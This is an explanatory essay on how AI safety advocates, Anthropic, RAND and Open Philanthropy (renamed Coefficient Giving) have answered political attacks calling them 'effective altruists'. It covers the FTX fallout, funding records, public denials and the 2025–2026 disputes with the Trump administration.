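# How AI safety advocates have answered the "effective altruist" label

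## What the label says and what would count as answering it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began around 2009 and whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and time. Reducing risks from artificial intelligence is one of its main causes. Since 2023, opponents of AI regulation in the United States have also called people, groups and bills "effective altruist" to discredit them. Advocates of AI safety rules have found this label awkward to answer because it is partly accurate for many of them.

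### The movement and its causes

The founding idea of effective altruism goes back to 1972, when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) explainer in The Standard, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good individual charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income. The Oxford group voted for the name "effective altruism" in late 2011 because it needed a title for an umbrella charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The charity's founders did not expect the public ever to hear the name.

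Effective altruism's early work was about poverty. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a column defending the movement, Singer cites GiveWell's own estimate that donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends and that these gifts will save over 340,000 lives. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports the movement, told AFP that its three big causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which he called "the most controversial one".

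AI came in through that third cause, by the same reasoning that had led members to focus on malaria. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, and people not yet born count, then an event that kills everyone is worse than any ordinary disaster because it also prevents every later generation. A small cut in its probability can then look more valuable than a certain but limited good today. Members who reason this way call themselves longtermists. They worried about nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and took seriously the possibility that an AI more capable than people might wipe out humanity. Many had met the argument about AI among the rationalists, a neighbouring online community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

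AI is still only part of what the movement funds. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026 that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI, though he gave no figures in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). People in Washington, however, mainly notice the AI funding.

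### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was for a time the movement's most famous donor. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, recounts that MacAskill advised the young Bankman-Fried that he could do more good by earning a fortune in finance and giving it away than by working for a charity. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, championed the movement in public and invested early in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, he misappropriated billions of dollars of customers' deposits and defrauded investors of more than $1.7 billion.

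The movement first replied within days. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Statement on recent events* (2022), its staff wrote that the alleged conduct "could not be further from our values" and that the movement was not about a single individual. The statement clearly disowned the fraud but left out MacAskill's part in Bankman-Fried's career and the grants that organisations in the movement had taken from Bankman-Fried. Critics later asked about both. MacAskill wrote that month of his dismay and shame. Robinson describes several difficult years, followed by a recovery.

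Critics on the left saw more than fraud in the Bankman-Fried case. An essay in The New Republic from autumn 2026 treats him as a symptom of a philosophy that lets the very rich describe the pursuit of wealth as a service to humanity.

### How the label entered the fight over AI rules

POLITICO, the Washington news outlet, brought effective altruism into the AI debate on 13 October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). The article reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work, and most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public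 Service, a non-profit that it had "effectively created" in 2022, in Bordelon's words, and it had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for the three senators closest to the majority leader's AI plans. Another fellow, who came straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was then proposing licences for developers of advanced AI. Bordelon introduced effective altruism as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried".

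Most of the critics he quoted wanted more regulation of AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the few firms able to comply.

The subject stayed in the news after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, because all the board members who were not employees had ties to effective altruism. In December a POLITICO follow-up, summarised in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, reported that researchers at the think tank RAND had shaped President Biden's executive order on AI and that RAND had received more than $15 million in grants from Open Philanthropy that year. In January 2024 VentureBeat repeated an anonymous biosecurity researcher's description of the movement's presence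 in Washington as "an epic infiltration". The label also came up in 2024 in the fight over SB 1047, a California safety bill for frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time). In 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner covered the Horizon fellowships in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces his case to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt. Weiss-Blatt attributes more than $1 billion of their funding to a handful of donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent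 of Chinese respondents, compared with 39 percent of Americans, thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms.

The donor map is evidence about money, but the poll is poor evidence of what the money achieved, since China and the United States differ in many ways besides their philanthropists. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, made a better objection to Roytburg: most people who dislike AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the subjects the donors are supposed to have paid to promote.

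Ten months later, officials were attacking the movement by name, and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

### Four charges

People who use the label make four accusations at once, and a reply to one of them leaves the others standing.

The first charge is that effective altruists hold odd beliefs, such as that AI may kill everyone, that shrimp deserve charity, and that people who do not yet exist have claims on the living. A memo that AFP attributes to the White House accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families". What a particular person has said on these subjects is a matter of record. Whether those beliefs are odd is a judgement, though polls can show how common they are. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan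 and Forlini, 2026) cites a POLITICO poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, so the worry about extinction is no longer peculiar to the movement. Robinson concedes some of the charge, telling AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" that people misread them. The movement's make-up does not help either. A 2024 survey found that 70 percent of members were left-leaning and 75 percent were white, with an average age of about 32.

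The charge of hidden money is the easiest to check, at least where records exist. Bordelon could list Open Philanthropy's grants: $5.5 million to RAND in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity, $97 million in two grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised that year's public letter on the "risk of extinction from AI". The money was only partly hidden. Horizon listed its fellows and their past employers on its website, which is how Bordelon knew about the fellow from OpenAI, but Open Philanthropy would not tell him what it had spent on the fellowships since the first grant. Some records are not public because US law lets a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may lobby and do some election work, keep its donors' names private.

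Another claim is that a small network coordinates the whole effort. Anyone can verify the personal ties. Karnofsky, who went on from GiveWell to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and RAND's chief executive was a member of the trust that Anthropic had set up to oversee the company. Coordination is harder to establish because it requires evidence that somebody directed somebody else. The closest evidence in Bordelon's article is an April 2023 email in which a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, circulated a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the document was not final.

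Later versions of this charge rest on weaker evidence. The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, a hostile account of the summer 2026 calls for a slowdown in AI, alleges a "premeditated effort" and cites accounts on the movement's web forum, former employers and overlapping political donations. This evidence shows that people know one another and share funders, but not that they followed a plan. The *INVESTIGATION* also reports that about 1,300 employees of the leading American labs signed the main open letter, a group that would be hard for a small network to steer. Roytburg reports the same dispute over Weiss-Blatt's map, with Weiss-Blatt calling the ecosystem top-down and Adelstein calling it "more fragmented and less sinister".

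The last charge is that safety rules serve a company. In 2023 critics named OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. By September 2026 the target was mostly Anthropic, whose chief executive Trump's allies were trying to make the face of AI "doomerism", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Shareholdings, grants and board seats can be checked, but whether a given rule would help a given company is an economic question on which informed people disagree. Raji thought licensing would protect the leaders; Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules confined to frontier models would burden the richest firms and spare start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", which is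 evidence against the idea that the company was behind it. A reader can check whether Moskovitz keeps his promise to put any return on his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy, but no record can settle why he invested.

The charges also conflict. In 2023 critics worried that the movement's rules would protect the big AI companies, while Sacks worries that they would cripple the American industry. An answer that reassured Raji, such as support for tougher rules on present-day harms, would give Sacks another reason to object.

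### Two tests

The first test is whether an answer weakened the label. Four signs suggest that it did: news coverage stops leading with the tie to effective altruism, opponents switch to a different argument, legislators vote without regard to the label, and new allies stay after someone uses it against them. None is conclusive alone, because reporters also drop stale subjects and legislators have many reasons for a vote.

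The second test is whether the answer looked evasive. An answer looks evasive if it passes over the question asked, if public records contradict it, or if other people found the tie to the movement before the person concerned mentioned it. An honest person can fail this test, because there are ordinary reasons for declining to give a number and few organisations volunteer facts about themselves. Disavowals, public statements that one does not belong to the movement or is not guided by it, are especially hard to check because the movement has no leader or formal membership. This test is independent of the first, since an evasive answer may still persuade people and a frank one may not.

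In 2023, Bordelon asked Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, about conflicts of interest. Zwetsloot said that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. He did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, which is the clearest sign of evasion in his replies. The record on screening is mixed. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy described the programme as open to people who shared its concern about global catastrophes, but added that applicants need not hold any particular worldview. That wording later disappeared from Horizon's page about the fellowship.

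The answer did little to stop the press from using the label. About two years later, the Washington Examiner returned to the same fellowship and seed grant, with effective altruism in the headline. The label did less damage on Capitol Hill, where Senator Martin Heinrich's office defended its fellow's work and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its own fellow full-time.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 reply to Sacks had a similar gap. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that the group valued technology, that AI carried unprecedented risks and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. This answered the charge of odd beliefs, but Sacks's main charge was about money, and the statement as Roytburg quoted it did not include how much the group had given or to whom.

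Advocates, funders, companies and candidates have tried five kinds of answer. The most direct is to deny the tie to effective altruism. An organisation can also change its name, or keep the name and defend it. Groups under pressure over their funding can publish their donors, or decline to and accept the suspicion. A campaign can put forward people from outside the movement. A bill's sponsors can rewrite it around transparency or child safety, so they no longer have to win an argument about extinction.

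## Denying the tie: Anthropic and RAND

By September 2026 Anthropic was the main target of the "effective altruist" label, and its leaders had been denying for a year and a half that they belonged to the movement. RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the federal government, gave a similar answer in September 2025 on behalf of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Both had long-standing public ties to effective altruism, so anyone could check their answers against the record.

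### What Anthropic's leaders said

In January 2025 Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy and husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, to work on its safety strategy. Anthropic did not announce the appointment. Fortune (2025) reported it in February, after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile, and a company spokesperson confirmed it.

In a Wired profile of Anthropic published the following month, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", that she did not "identify with that terminology" and that it struck her as "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee and a philosopher who helps write the document that sets out Claude's values, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization or anything". Wired mentioned beside her remark that she used to be married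 to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, just as it mentioned Karnofsky beside Daniela Amodei's.

Nobody can contradict Daniela Amodei about whether she identifies with the term, but other parts of her answer hold up less well. She may well be no expert compared with her husband, but most readers would take the remark to mean that she knew little about the movement. "Outdated" is a claim about how other people use the word, and it was hard to defend when the Centre for Effective Altruism was planning to build up the name as a brand. Askell conceded more, saying that effective altruists worked at Anthropic and denying only that their ideas defined the organisation. That leaves open how many there were and how senior they were.

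In 2026 Daniela Amodei gave TIME a softer answer, conceding shared ideas and denying only affiliation. She compared the relationship to the way people "overlap with a political ideology in some ways, but don't have a political affiliation". In the same paragraph, TIME itself added that the Amodeis had begun giving to GiveWell in their twenties. The interview was most likely for "The War for AI", a cover story by Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo. Booth's *Behind my first TIME cover* describes reporting the story while the Defense Department was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American company before.

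Her brother Dario, the chief executive, has insisted in press interviews that he is not a member, according to Curi and Caputo, who cite Vanity Fair. Like most disavowals of effective altruism, the denial is almost impossible to disprove and not very informative, because someone could accept the movement's entire argument about AI and still truthfully say they were not a member. As reported, it also leaves open whether he was ever involved and how far he still agrees with the movement.

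He has handled the word "doomer" differently. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he rejected the word on the Big Technology Podcast and named his father's death from an illness in 2006 as a driving force behind his views on AI. Whether or not this persuades listeners, it gives them an alternative to his critics' account of his motives, which a denial of membership does not.

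### The public record

Much of the evidence about Anthropic's founders comes from the founders themselves. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Dario also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, and Daniela Amodei said on a podcast that he had been "a very early GiveWell fan", in 2007 or 2008. Another co-founder, Chris Olah, recalled in an interview that Dario was giving GiveWell substantial sums from his graduate-student stipend in 2012 and 2013, and that this helped bring him into contact with Karnofsky. *Anthropic’s IPO Will Make Its Effective Altruist-Aligned Founders Worth Hundreds of Billions*, a hostile article in the newsletter Dossier, repeats Olah's recollection and makes its case without leaked material.

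Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, adds that co-founder Jack Clark signed the same pledge. It also cites a 2019 blog post by another co-founder, Ben Mann, titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Transformer is a friendly source in one respect, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which it discloses midway through the article.

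Dario Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and both Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy at the time. Anthropic's early investors included Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also been one of the movement's largest funders.

The strongest evidence against Askell's remark is the membership of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can in theory exercise significant control over the company. In March 2025, all three of its members had ties to effective altruism. Zachary Robinson was running the Centre for Effective Altruism, Neil Buddy Shah had been GiveWell's managing director, and Kanika Bahl runs Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has long supported. Matheny of RAND had served alongside them but had left by then.

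The evidence about ordinary staff is more mixed. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. Transformer calculates that this was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab. The Financial Times later counted more than 60 current and former employees who had taken the 10 percent pledge. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish business article published by Dagens PS in November 2026, repeats that figure. These numbers are high for a technology company but small relative to a workforce in the thousands, so Askell could fairly have said that most of her colleagues had nothing to do with the movement.

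The record also fits an innocent reading of Dario Amodei's denial. GiveWell focuses on poverty, and he admired it before anyone had coined the term "effective altruism". He may also have signed the pledge before the movement had its name. Someone can give to malaria charities for years without feeling part of a movement. In January 2026 he defended giving in an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that he attacked rich people who think philanthropy "inevitably fraudulent or useless" and cited the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American programme against AIDS abroad. Saving the most lives is the movement's own standard, though both of his examples came from outside it. He could have briefly explained his giving this way in 2025. His sister's remarks to Wired are harder to reconcile with the record because she spoke as though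 the subject were remote from her.

### The argument inside the movement

The sharpest criticism of the Wired interview came from people who liked effective altruism. On 30 March 2025 the pseudonymous burner2, in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, compared the quotations with the pledges, the house, the trust and the investors. The title echoes the words OpenAI's board used when it dismissed Sam Altman. burner2 accepted that the Amodeis need not call themselves effective altruists and that Anthropic need not present itself as an organisation of the movement, but objected to the suggestion that no strong ties existed. burner2 suggested saying instead that many people at Anthropic "are motivated by EA principles", and argued that a company that is evasive about something easy to look up is harder to trust when the stakes are higher.

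An Anthropic employee who replied agreed with much of this. He said that he and many of his colleagues identified as effective altruists, and that the company was far closer to the movement than almost any other large firm, though much further from it than the movement's own organisations. He would not have said what his colleagues said, but he thought the quotations were misleading in isolation, and said it is hard to look good when a journalist has searched your past statements for the most damaging ones. He added that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from within the movement.

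Another reader found a 2017 wedding page on which the couple wrote that they were "both excited about effective altruism". Several people thought it unfair to use a wedding page against anyone. Others answered that the complaint was about what she had told a magazine, and that the president of a leading AI company should expect people to check her statements. The page is fair evidence that she knew and liked the movement in 2017, but it doesn't show what she thought eight years later, since people do leave movements.

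Another complaint was that Anthropic's silence harmed a community that others had built and from which the company had drawn staff and early money. If everyone who benefits from that community declines to say so for fear of embarrassment, only people with nothing to lose will represent it in public, and its reputation will get worse. Each person's caution is reasonable, but the combined effect is bad for all of them. Others thought the company had given plenty back through its safety research and the shares its founders had promised to charity.

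The best defence of Anthropic's distance from effective altruism drew on the example of FTX. Bankman-Fried talked about effective altruism constantly and made it part of his company's appeal, which left the movement exposed when he turned out to be a criminal. On this view, Anthropic's distance helps both sides, because any future scandal at the company would harm the movement less, and the company avoids the movement's bad reputation.

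The member who made this case still had mixed feelings about the Wired quotations, and a commenter explained why the defence does not cover them. The commenter wrote that keeping one's distance is fine, but that pretending not to know the movement, or never to have been involved, makes the speaker look shifty and the movement look toxic. The commenter suggested admitting some overlap, calling effective altruism a nice philosophy for the most part, and adding that it was "not a guiding light of what we're doing here". This reply would keep all the distance the member defended, and an opponent would find little in the record to contradict it.

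Daniela Amodei told TIME something close to this. Members of the movement who noticed the change disagreed about its cause. Some thought the new line was simply more accurate, while others thought the company had been mocked too much after the Wired article to keep the old one. Both explanations could be true, and the new answer was better either way.

### How reporters used the denial

In October 2026 AFP opened its explainer on effective altruism with Dario Amodei's denial. In the version The Standard carried, the second sentence began with "But" and said that his personal and professional circle was entwined with the movement. The marriage, the shared house and Bankman-Fried's investment came further down. La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026) had the same opening in the same order, in Spanish. The denial let AFP open with a contradiction instead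 of a dull list of acquaintances.

Transformer, which is much closer to the movement, also granted that the Amodeis had distanced themselves but said that their entanglement mattered anyway because of the money. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, Transformer put those pledges at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history. Where that much money goes matters to anyone who works on AI policy, far more than who belongs to the movement, and denying membership does not settle it.

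Dagens PS wrote after Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 that the movement's way of thinking had become part of the company's identity. That is nearly the opposite of what Askell had said. By then, the company had made giving part of its structure, with a public benefit fund due to receive shares worth 5 percent of the company. The article also cautioned that the founders' pledges are voluntary and that they can withdraw them.

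Curi and Caputo treated the denial most generously, giving it the usual space for a reply in their account of the White House memo, which had called the family ties "The Anthropic knot". But they printed the reply from Wired, which was then eighteen months old, and left out the softer comments to TIME. The denials failed the first of the two tests, whether news coverage stops leading with the tie, and AFP led with the denial itself.

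### Answering Sacks without mentioning the movement

Dario Amodei made his longest public reply to the administration in October 2025. Clark had published a talk in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. David Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening the public to get rules that suited it. After Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a large Democratic donor, defended the company, Sacks added that Anthropic's real agenda was to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes the exchange.

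*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) did not name Sacks or mention effective altruism. Amodei began by agreeing with Vice President JD Vance, then listed what Anthropic had done with the government: a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, Claude for federal agencies at $1, and public praise for the president's AI plan. Anthropic had opposed one proposal, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which he noted the Senate had rejected 99 to 1.

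On regulatory capture, he pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption to protect start-ups. On bias, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that rated an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most competitors' models.

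Sacks had accused Anthropic of self-interest and left-wing politics, and he did not mention effective altruism in the posts that 404 Media quotes. Amodei answered what Sacks had said, so leaving the movement out does not seem evasive. A paragraph about GiveWell would have given Sacks a subject he had not yet raised. 404 Media called Amodei's list of agreements grovelling and remarked that he never explained why the chief executive of an American company felt obliged to say such things, but it considered his points on SB 53 and on bias more substantive.

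The statement did not end the quarrel. In November Fortune (2025) was still reporting the company's efforts to prove its political neutrality, and Sacks had moved on to the donors behind the "Doomer Industrial Complex", to which Amodei's list of contracts was irrelevant. The Defense Department, first on that list, fell out with Anthropic over the contract in 2026. When some of Anthropic's staff asked that year about a meeting with Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president, according to Curi and Caputo. The contract dispute makes it impossible to isolate the statement's effect, but agreement on energy policy is unlikely to win over an official who finds Amodei strange.

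### RAND's reply on behalf of its chief executive

In its September 2025 article on Matheny, Fox News presented effective altruism as a possible obstacle to Trump's AI plans and called Matheny, who had worked on technology in the Biden White House, a leader of the movement. Its main source, an unnamed former Defense Department official, said Matheny had been deliberately placing people who shared his "AI-doomerism worldview" in government and at its contractors. The official named none of them in the remarks Fox News quoted.

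The story carried weight because of a speech Matheny had made to an effective altruism forum in 2017, when he worked at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research office. He told the audience that there was "low-hanging fruit" in government jobs that "we should be picking as effective altruists". Even "fairly junior positions", he said, could "wield incredible influence". He also recommended working with government contractors and at think tanks. Five years later, he became head of RAND, a think tank.

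RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny thinks good policy analysis needs a wide range of views and that his interest is in "encouraging talented young people to embrace public service". The spokesperson also said that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approaches AI, and that its researchers look at opportunities as well as dangers. The reply about public service describes the speech fairly but leaves out its audience. Matheny was encouraging young effective altruists to enter public service, and he expected them to act as effective altruists once they had the jobs. In the remarks that Fox News printed, the spokesperson did not say whether Matheny still considers himself an effective altruist.

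The spokesperson's "not the lens" answer holds up better, and some of the support comes from the Fox News article itself. Its examples of RAND's warnings about AI include posts about the economics of cybersecurity and about people using chatbots for mental health support, neither of which has much to do with extinction. Open Philanthropy did give RAND more than $15 million in 2023, but an institution of RAND's size can take that money and still study AI from many directions, so the answer is probably true of the organisation as a whole. However, the spokesperson was answering about RAND, while the article's accusation was about Matheny.

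The spokesperson's best answer was about President Biden's executive order on AI. Matheny had "no role" in writing it, the spokesperson said, but RAND researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. Because the spokesperson acknowledged RAND's involvement, a reader who already knew of it had no reason to doubt the denial about Matheny. Fox News's argument that the order mirrored the movement's goals was weak. It relied on the order's mention of mitigating AI's "substantial risks", a phrase that almost any government could have written. The harms Fox News quoted from the order included fraud, discrimination and disinformation, which critics like Deborah Raji had wanted Washington to focus on instead of extinction.

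RAND also listed the parts of Trump's AI Action Plan its researchers were working on, from secure data centres to biosecurity, and said Matheny accepted that the new administration might see things differently. Like Amodei a month later, RAND cited its usefulness to the government as a reason to drop the subject. Fox News printed all of this, but its story still focused on effective altruism.

### When a denial can work

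A denial is most likely to work when the accusation is specific and false, such as "Matheny wrote the Biden order" or "Anthropic's law would crush start-ups". A sceptic can look up the answer to either. "You are an effective altruist" stands for all four charges at once, and none of them is about membership, so replying "I am not a member" doesn't address any of them.

Denial is also easier for people with no history in the movement, because for them it is true. The Amodeis and Matheny had long public records that reporters already knew about, so reporters filled in whatever they left out. Most Americans, however, may never have heard of the movement. During the argument over Wired, one member guessed that perhaps 20 percent of people in the technology industry would recognise its name, though another thought the figure was higher among those who work on AI in Silicon Valley. A denial aimed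 at the general public may do little except make people aware that there is something to deny. It would take experiments, not press coverage, to find out whether it also reassures some of them.

An opponent could have put a partial admission, such as "Many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles," in an advertisement, which could not be done with a chain of marriages and old pledges. In early 2025 Anthropic was selling to a new administration that already disliked its politics, so it was sensible to be cautious about making such an admission. RAND had more to lose because it depends on federal contracts and would have been making an admission about its chief executive while a hostile outlet was asking whether he was planting people in government.

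Acknowledging the tie would also have hurt the safety groups that the movement funds, by making it harder to treat them as independent of Anthropic. One participant in the 2025 argument thought that an informed observer would then expect those groups to prove their proposals were free of the company's interests, which is difficult in such a technical field. The worry has grown with the company's value. Karnofsky himself has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the sort of non-profit that might review its safety claims. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, already accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests.

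But the denials did not prevent this. Transformer, Dossier and the White House memo all made the connection without any admission to work from. Daniela Amodei came closest to trying the franker approach in her answer to TIME, and it seems to have done her no harm. The parts of the memo that Curi and Caputo quote use her marriage against her, not her words. If she had said in March 2025 what she said a year later, critics inside the movement would have lost most of their grounds for complaint, and the record would have supported the reply that Axios printed in September 2026.

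## Changing the name or defending it: Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism

Open Philanthropy had funded much of the effective altruism movement, so it could hardly have denied a connection, as the Amodeis did. On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and it did not mention the movement in its published reasons. By then many individuals were calling themselves "EA-adjacent", meaning close to the movement but not part of it, and some had left it entirely. The Centre for Effective Altruism chose to defend the label.

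### The reasons for the new name

Coefficient Giving changed its name mainly because it wanted to advise more rich donors, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025). For a decade it had worked mostly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. It had directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and over twice as much in 2025, and Berger invited anyone who hoped to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch.

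Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), written by its director of communications, adds smaller reasons for the change. Outsiders often confused the organisation with better-known groups. The founders had also chosen the word "Open" in 2014 partly to signal unusual openness. Staff used to publish notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, and even wrote about the possible drawbacks of new hires, but this became impractical as the organisation grew. The leadership began debating a change in February 2025, hired a naming agency and told staff the new name in October. Sacks's post attacking the donors appeared in November, so it cannot have prompted the change.

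On the day of the announcement, Gertler (2025), a member of staff, posted *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gertler answered "Nope" to the question of whether the organisation's relationship with effective altruism would change, a point the two public texts left out, and said that Coefficient Giving would go on funding groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gertler also said that, under the old name, some journalists had thought the organisation was part of OpenAI and some would-be grantees had mistaken it for George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

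Both accounts were public, and they don't contradict each other. But a general reader had to find a specialist forum to learn that the tie was intact, and an opponent who compares the two texts can argue that the funder tells the movement one thing and everyone else another. Including a sentence from Gertler's post in Berger's essay would have prevented that argument.

There is little public evidence on whether reputation played a part in the name change. In Vox's launch-day interview, *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), Berger denied that the change was meant to solve a problem, but the question was about relying on one donor, not about the movement's image. Around the same time, Forbes India's *Change agents* reported that Tuna embraces effective altruism but prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". That preference would make a neutral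 name welcome, but it doesn't show that anyone chose the name for that reason. The name would also be a poor way to hide the organisation's outlook, since Berger told Vox that the "efficient" in "coefficient" stands for cost-effectiveness, the movement's founding idea.

### What changed besides the name

The organisation made a bigger change to how it raises money, turning its programme areas into funds that other donors can join. Two funds already worked this way, one against lead poisoning, with more than $125 million from a dozen donors, and one for economic growth, with more than $120 million. Tuna later told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the new name marked the start of "an explicitly multidonor organization".

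A wider set of donors could weaken the claim that one couple pays for the whole AI safety movement, but so far it has done little to. Outside donors gave more than $300 million in the two years before the announcement, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of that money went to global health. The AI grants, which opponents object to, probably still depend heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna.

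Another change may make it harder to follow the money, for example by adding up the AI grants as Bordelon did in 2023. Each fund now shows its own "featured grants" where the organisation used to have one central database, and lists only the donors who agree to be named. Separate lists make sense for donors, since someone interested in lead poisoning has no use for a list of AI grants. But the change is awkward for an organisation that dropped "Open" from its name while critics were complaining of hidden money.

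Moskovitz and Tuna did more to answer the charge of self-interest before the renaming, when they moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes India valued the shares at about $500 million that November. Tuna said they wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple gave up the chance to profit personally from the shares, which no change of name could have done. Critics can still object that a non-profit holding Anthropic shares has an interest in the company's success.

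### The old name and the movement after November 2025

Eight days before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy answered Sacks in a reply to Roytburg. Its spokesperson ended the reply by saying that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. With "nonpartisan", the spokesperson addressed a suspicion about politics, but no part of the reply dealt with the money. Adelstein did address the money, telling Roytburg that if a risk is serious, the fact that some wealthy people agree is no argument against it.

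The word "nonpartisan" also gave critics a reason to look through the group's other grants. In February 2026 Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* listed money the group had given to criminal justice campaigns under its old name, Open Philanthropy, including $11.75 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice between 2016 and 2018. A spokesperson replied that these grants were meant to improve public safety and reduce government spending, and that they had stopped in 2021.

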